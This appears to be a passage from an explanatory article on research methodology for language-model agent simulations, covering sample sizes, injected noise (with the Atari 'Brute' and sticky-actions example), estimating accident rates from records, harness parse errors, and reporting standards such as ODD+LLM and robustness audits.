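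A researcher needs 59 runs without an event to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. Comparing two arms can take more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 19%, each arm needs about 70 runs, but for a rise from 4% to 7% it needs about 900. Counting turns instead of runs doesn't solve the problem, because turns in the same run affect one another.

Small samples can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first results, based on 100 population runs per condition, noise seemed to increase cooperative takeovers among Gemini 3.1 Pro's default strategies. With 500 runs, noise reduced them by 6 percentage points. Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the earlier result to chance, though replacing incomplete strategy sets may also have contributed.

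### Why keep the noise

An older problem with video games shows what researchers could miss if they left accidents out altogether for simplicity. AI researchers used to test learning programs on Atari games that always responded to the same moves in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a deliberately crude program called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

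The researchers then introduced sticky actions, which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the average for DQN, which learns to respond to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's average fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's rose slightly from 673 to 687. The noise exposed memorised play without making the games much harder for programs that responded to the screen.

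The form of the noise mattered. Starting each game from a random position would not have stopped the Brute, because everything after the start would still have been predictable. Replacing actions with random ones could have made some games unfairly hard, since one wrong move in Q\*bert can send the player off the edge. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for this kind of research, turned sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of the two programs it compared, but the better program stayed ahead.

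The Brute's weakness was visible only because the researchers reported scores both with and without noise. The same design would be useful for studying language models, but it would reveal less about them, because a model can keep following a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat after an error.

Real systems also fail, and a model that behaves well only when nothing goes wrong may not be safe to deploy.

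### Choosing a rate from records

The best source for a realistic noise rate would be records of similar systems in use. If a company found 6 accidents in 20,000 commands, the rate would be 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.07%. The records could also show whether accidents tend to escalate. If four were failures to act and two went further than intended, a simulation in which every accident escalates would misrepresent them.

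Such records need a reliable count of commands, since a list of accidents alone isn't enough to calculate a rate. They will probably omit unnoticed errors, and errors may be more common in a crisis than in ordinary use. Records of nuclear accidents are sparse, so it would be more honest to give a range of rates than a single figure.

At an accident rate of 0.03% per action, only about 6 in 1,000 runs of 20 actions would include an accident. So researchers would still have to inject accidents more often and then scale the results down, as in the invented example.

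Errors that come from the harness are much easier to measure. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. The original paper didn't specify what happened when the software couldn't read a reply, so they tried two rules for handling unreadable replies. Fewer than 1% of calls produced one, and both rules gave the same result. Readers could have inferred from the rate alone that the choice of rule was unlikely to matter.

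### What researchers should report

Few papers report even this much. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and found that 93% did not report how often the software failed to read a reply. None of the 28 described its main call to the model fully enough to reproduce without guessing. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

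The proposed standard extends ODD, a template modellers already use to describe agent-based simulations. Researchers following it would state how the software extracts an action from a reply, what makes an action invalid, how many retries the software allows, what it does when the retries fail, what the other agents then see, and how often this happens. The new items cover accidental harness errors well but don't specifically mention errors that researchers inject on purpose. For those, a paper should also state the rate and whether it applies to each move or each round, the direction and size of the errors, who learns about them, and whether an error can end a run.

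*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) adds that stronger claims need more extensive checks. It distinguishes between exploratory findings, evidence about mechanisms, and policy advice, and recommends that researchers report which design choices they varied, which results changed, and which assumptions they left untested. By this standard, a study with one noise rate and no noise-free arm could report that models sometimes escalate after an accident, but could not be used to advise a defence ministry on how often they would.
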